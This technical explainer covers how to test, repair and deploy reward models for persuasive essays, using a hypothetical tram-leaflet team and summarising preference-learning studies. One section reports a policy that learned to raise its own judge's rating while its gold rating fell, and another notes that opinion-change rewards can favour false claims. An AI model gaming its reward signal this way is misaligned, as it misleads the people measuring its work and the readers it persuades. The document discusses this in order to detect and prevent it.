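A test with accurate labels can still fail to detect a working model if it pools readers with different tastes. Suppose every pair about trams contains an essay full of figures and a story about one commuter. Half the readers choose the essay 80% of the time, and the other half choose the story 80% of the time. A model that always picks the essay will match 80% of the first group's choices and 20% of the second's, or 50% overall. Random guessing would get the same score, although the model has learned the first group's taste as well as possible.

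A chatbot ranking based on everyone's votes can differ greatly from individual users' rankings. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted on at least 25 pairs, then compared these rankings with the pooled one. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the chess system that updates each player's score after every game, the average was 0.43. Roongta and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to distrust pooled rankings.

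Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between them can't reflect a difference in taste. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may instead be more sensitive to noise. The average user asked roughly 59 questions, and the data covered 20 chatbots. If a user's votes are spread evenly, each chatbot appears about six times, which leaves its win rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. A ranking built on so few results would correlate poorly with the pooled one even if every user had the same taste.

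The team also predicted users' ratings from the topics and style of their questions, which cut the error by 35% with Elo and 12% with Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. That is some evidence of personal taste, but they chose the prediction models' settings using the same 18 users they measured the error on, so the real gain is probably smaller. A fairer test of whether a user has personal taste would be to split their votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the pooled ranking does.

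Groups of readers provide stronger evidence because each group has many votes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI excerpts. When the AI worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13 for choosing the AI's), while the general readers preferred the AI's (an odds ratio of 1.82).

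The trained readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality than the general readers did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 compared with 0.08. A model tested against one general reader per pair would appear to perform poorly, whatever it had learned.

The experts and lay readers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* disagreed in the same way, and a test with equal numbers of each would show a 63% preference for the human text, which describes neither group. Lay readers often praised text that "flows well" or was easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. But after the developers trained the AI further on authors' books, both groups preferred its writing, experts at a rate of 62.2% and lay readers at 68.9%. Whether the groups' preferences cancel out therefore depends on the texts in the test, so the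 tram team can't rely on results from someone else's test.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's choices and found two clusters, one mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts. The method had no information about who was an expert. However, the groups came from different datasets and had read different stories, which may account for part of the split.

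To check whether the two kinds of reader have opposed tastes, the tram team should have both judge the same pairs and record which reader made each choice. With 150 judgments from each group, a 20-point difference between the model's scores on the two groups would be about 3.5 standard errors, too large to explain by chance.

### Showing that the test was at fault

Suppose the team checks its 300-pair test (all the results here are invented). It finds that the scoring program ignored the random display order for the 60 pairs covered on the first day. In another 40 pairs, the program cut off the end of at least one essay. The team restores the order and the missing text, then scores the model again without retraining it.

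| Pairs | Number | Matches before | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong display order | 60 | 30 | 37 |
| Essays cut off | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| No fault found | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| All | 300 | 159 (53%) | 172 (57%) |

Random guessing would now score 57% or higher only about once in 150 attempts. With one reader per pair, the noise formula predicted a score of 57% for a model that is right 70% of the time. To test that prediction, the team recruits four more readers per pair. If the model is right 70% of the time, its score against the majority of the five readers should rise to about 62%. It matches 183 of the 300 majority labels, or 61%. Correcting for the remaining errors in the majority labels gives a true accuracy of about 68%.

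This result would indicate that the test was the main problem, provided the team chose its corrections without knowing how they would affect the score. Anyone who tries enough exclusions will find some that raise it. One safeguard is to have a colleague who hasn't seen the model's choices decide which pairs need fixing. The team should also rescore the rule that picks the longer essay and a model trained on shuffled labels. If their scores rise as much as the reward model's, the corrections may have favoured a cue that has little to do with persuasion.

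The same checks could instead suggest that the model is at fault. If it still matched only 53% of labels after the repairs and with five readers per pair, the corrected estimate of its accuracy would be 55%, with an interval from about 46% to 64%. It would then be very unlikely that the model is right 70% of the time, and none of the listed faults could explain the score.

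## Repairing the reward model and deciding whether to use it

Some faults have obvious repairs, such as fixing the scoring software or replacing contrastive pairs that contain a cue that reveals the preferred answer. The harder cases are labels that record the wrong quality, right verdicts with bad reasons, vague criteria, and disagreement among readers. Researchers have tested repairs for all four, though mostly on general chatbot answers rather than persuasion.

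### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Suppose the tram team wants to know which essay convinces readers, but finds that its AI labels reflect how forceful an essay sounds. Having readers relabel all 5,000 pairs would be expensive. A few hundred reader labels alone would give the reward model little to learn from, and they would have little effect if the team pooled them with the far more numerous AI labels.

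Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use the human labels to correct the AI ones. Each training step combines three gradients:

update = a × (human labels, small batch) + b × (AI labels, large batch) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, small batch)

The two small-batch gradients come from the same pairs, so the difference between them shows how the AI labels mislead training. Earlier methods fix a at 1, which removes the AI's bias on average. But the updates are then erratic, because they depend on a few human labels however many AI labels the team adds. ABC-Align lets a fall below 1, which keeps a share (1 − a) of the AI's bias in return for steadier updates. When AI labels are plentiful, the best value is

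a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human-labelled pairs in the batch, and S is the variation in the human-label gradients that the AI labels can't account for. If B² equals S/n, a is 0.5, and quadrupling n raises it to 0.8. The software adjusts a and b during training, partly by comparing two halves of the human-labelled batch.

The team trained the scoring layer of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a public preference dataset. They kept the original labels on 1% of the pairs (about 780) as the human labels, and flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random to imitate an AI labeller. The reward model scored 77% on held-out pairs. A method that fixes *a* at 1 scored 70%, and training on the human labels alone scored 64%.

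Randomly flipped labels are an easy case because they seldom change which answer a model learns to prefer. A more relevant test used small reward models as the AI labellers, and their mistakes clustered on features such as length and formatting. In that test, 5% of the labels were human.

| AI labeller's agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Pooled labels | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
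| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

The last row is puzzling because that labeller was an untrained scoring layer. Its labels held no useful information, so ABC-Align should have done about as well as the human labels alone. It scored five points higher, which could be chance or a side effect of the training. Another experiment in the paper, with more human labels and fewer flips than the first, gives an accuracy of only about 68%. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

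ABC-Align also assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole pool. The tram team therefore can't combine AI labels on contrastive pairs with reader labels on human-written essays. It should build a pool of competent essays, have the AI label every pair, and ask readers to label several hundred pairs chosen at random, none of them from the final test. Each pair may need several readers, because noisy labels raise S, which lowers a and leaves more of the AI's bias in the reward model.

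### Rewarding good reasons as well as right verdicts

Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone can reward a generative reward model for a poor argument. *EnGRICH* uses human critiques to check the argument too. Its training data had 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came with a person's written critique. From these critiques, one helper model learned to list the key points that a good judgment of a given pair should make. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's own critique, which then gets the score

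score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of this score for a right one. If all its attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it revises one attempt using the marked key points, without seeing the label. Training uses the revision if its verdict is right.

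The first helper's training continues on the 48,000 pairs without critiques, where it gets a higher reward when its key points score critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with incorrect ones. The table shows results for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on two sets of writing pairs: Reddit stories from LitBench and Chatbot Arena pairs from the Writing Quality benchmark.

| Training | LitBench | Chatbot Arena writing |
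|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Imitating human critiques | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| DPO | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Imitating the critiques lowered accuracy on LitBench, much as imitating GPT-4.1's explanations had for Fein and colleagues. Using the critiques to reward the model's own reasoning worked better, although its lead over DPO on LitBench was negligible. When the team rewarded critiques only on the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, accuracy fell to 66.6% and 61.4%, so most of the gain depended on applying what was learned from the human critiques to the other pairs.

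The critiques also became more reliable. Among those with correct verdicts, GPT-5.5 judged 17% unreliable after comparing them with human critiques, versus 26% when the reward ignored the critique's score.

But the scalar model that Fein and colleagues trained only on LitBench's own pairs scored 78%, well above EnGRICH's 69.6%. If a reward model serves one group of readers, money may therefore be better spent on more labels from those readers than on critiques. Critiques of persuasive essays have a further problem, because readers may not know what changed their minds. Wu found that people often defended an answer they had rejected.

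### Learning the criteria

A judge model told only to pick "the more persuasive essay" has to supply its own criteria. In Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues train a second model to write a rubric of criteria from the prompt alone. The judge then receives the prompt, both answers and the rubric, checks each criterion and gives a verdict.

The judge and the rubric writer both start from Qwen3-8B and first imitate synthetic examples. They then take turns learning from preference labels. The judge trains first, with the rubrics held fixed, and earns reward for matching the label and for addressing every criterion. The judge is then held fixed while the rubric writer trains, earning 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer and 0 if not. Reversing this order lowered the average on ten general tests from 74.8 to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer unreliable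 feedback.

An earlier pair of models trained only to imitate examples averaged 70.1, and an untrained pair averaged 58.9. Rubric-ARM's largest gain over the earlier pair, 9.6 points, came on a test of following explicit instructions, where a rubric can state hard rules. The gain on WritingPreferenceBench was smaller, from 60.3% to 63.2%. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored 39.3 on a creative-writing test, 0.5 points above the best rival.

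A learned rubric inherits the faults of its labels. If the labels favour forceful essays, the rubric writer will earn reward for writing a criterion such as "uses confident language". But the team can read that criterion and recognise the problem, so a learned rubric is useful for diagnosing faults in the labels even if it adds little accuracy.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

When readers disagree, a single winner per pair discards information. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, described two such cases. Some questions have several good answers, such as whether summer or fall is the best season. In other pairs, the answers are equivalent, such as "fall" and "autumn". The team had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and set a margin from the votes:

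m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

An 8–2 split gives a margin of 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. Adding this margin to the usual loss required the model to separate the scores further when more of the votes agreed.

To test this, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one right answer. Equivalent answers were no harder for the original model than distinct ones.

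The gain is small, and the annotators were guessing what others would prefer. The ten votes also came from one model, so they may show its uncertainty rather than the range of human opinion. The loss is also flawed because it pushes the scores apart on a 5–5 pair even with a margin of zero, which a soft label of 50% would not do.

Later work gives each answer a range of possible scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that pairwise choices alone can't determine this range. If 60% of readers choose essay A over essay B, the essays' average scores might be close together with little spread, or far apart with a wide spread. The paper resolves this by using coarse quality labels to fix the scale. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the distribution of scores to have several peaks, and finds that separate peaks appear more often where human ratings are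 more divided.

Another approach keeps track of who gave each label. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few reward functions that all annotators share and a set of weights for each annotator. In the tram case, one function might reward figures and another personal stories, and each reader would weight them differently. This needs far fewer labels than training a separate reward model for every reader, but so far it is only a proof of concept.

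None of this helps if the final step reduces the spread of preferences to one score again, a problem that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises about methods meant to respect diverse preferences. A team should first decide how it will use the spread. It could write different essays for different readers, or choose an essay that no group strongly dislikes. If it will only publish the essay with the highest average score, soft labels are probably enough.

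### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse writer

A repaired reward model may score higher on test pairs without being better to train with. In their experiments with short stories, Raychev and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as what they call the gold judge. It matched 79% of held-out vote rankings. They used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the relabelled pairs.

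Some of these judges answered directly and others reasoned first. For the reasoning judges, the team chose reinforcement learning, which had raised a four-billion-parameter model's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the model on its own reasoning, filtered by verdict, had reached only 60.7%. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only ones at every size. The team then used both kinds of judge to train policies. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. Unless the two verdicts cancelled out, DPO trained the policy toward the preferred story. The gold judge rated the policies by Elo throughout. The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy led at its best point.

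| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

The less accurate judges trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. Their average lead was 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer their policy's story about 67% of the time. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

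Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a reasoning judge. One judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. In another run, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The policy had evidently learned to get higher ratings from that judge in ways the gold judge didn't reward.

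These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train with. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by imitating labels, so they differed in both training objective and answer format. The gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so its preferences may be closer to those of the answer-only judges. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42, close to an even split.

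People did not check the finished stories either, and Fein and colleagues' reward model, trained on the same kind of data as the gold judge, had been weak at predicting which AI stories people preferred. Dull writing can also get a high gold rating. When both models had four billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy opened with the same line.

### Evidence from general chatbots

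In an earlier study with human votes, accuracy was a much better guide. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. They had nine reward models each score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They used the scores to build preference pairs, trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO, and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where they and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes in total.

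Pairwise accuracy on human votes was among the best predictors of the results, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted them slightly better, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly lower than the Llama model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

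With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, which makes the best measure look better than it is. The training used a fixed set of answers, so the policy had less chance to exploit the reward model than it would in reinforcement learning.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a much weaker link. They trained four small language models by reinforcement learning with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This study also has the weakness of using another reward model in place of human judgment.

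Their theory explains why equally accurate reward models can have different effects. Training mostly makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. Ranking gibberish above a dull essay is therefore harmless if both score below that average, and errors on text that the policy almost never writes matter little. Scoring decent essays too low can even speed up learning if the policy often writes them and rarely writes excellent ones, because rewarding the decent ones may keep it stuck at that level. When the team stopped counting errors in which the worse answer scored below the policy's average, accuracy usually predicted a reward model's effect better, but still not well.

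### What to check before using it

A modestly accurate reward model can still be useful for best-of-n selection. If reward scores and the true quality of drafts both follow bell curves with correlation c, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c) / π

Choosing the top-scoring of 12 drafts raises average quality by 1.63 × c standard deviations.

| True pairwise accuracy | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent rank among 100 drafts, from the worst |
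|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50th |
| 55% | 0.25 | 60th |
| 60% | 0.50 | 69th |
| 70% | 0.96 | 83rd |
| 100% | 1.63 | 95th |

The accuracy in this table is measured on drafts by the model that will write the essays, then corrected for noisy labels. Accuracy on other people's benchmarks is a poor substitute. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on five general benchmarks correlated at 0.89 to 0.98 with one another, so good scores on several of them are little more informative than a good score on one. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests for each user's own criteria, reports that its scores predicted the results of best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks did.

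The tram team should therefore have its AI write new essays and test the reward model on pairs of them, labeled by the intended readers. It should report accuracy for each topic and kind of reader, because the weakest category may matter most. To test the reward model in use, it should then ask readers to compare the top-scoring of 12 essays with one chosen at random. If the reward model's true accuracy is 60%, the top-scoring essay would be better about 64% of the time. But readers as inconsistent as those who judged arguments about plastics would prefer it only about 55% of the time, so the team would need roughly 800 comparisons to confirm the benefit.

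Reinforcement learning needs closer supervision because the policy keeps changing. The team should save the policy at regular intervals and have readers compare the output of each saved version with the original's. If the reward rises but readers' preference for the newer versions doesn't, the team should stop training and go back to an earlier version. It should also count repeated openings and check factual claims, because repetition and factual errors may not lower the reward.

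Sometimes the team shouldn't train a reward model. If its readers are as inconsistent as some of Ghafouri and colleagues' annotators, collecting more labels may only add guesses. If the town needs only one leaflet, readers can choose among ten drafts directly. If a prompted AI judge already predicts readers' choices well, training a reward model is worthwhile only when the team has a great many drafts to score.

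A reward model may also add little when the model writing the essays is already strong. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made commercial chatbots only slightly more persuasive, while prompting them to use facts and evidence made a larger difference. The tram team should therefore try a better prompt before it pays for thousands of labels. If it can't afford to check the essays' claims, it shouldn't train on opinion change, which can reward false claims as readily as true ones.
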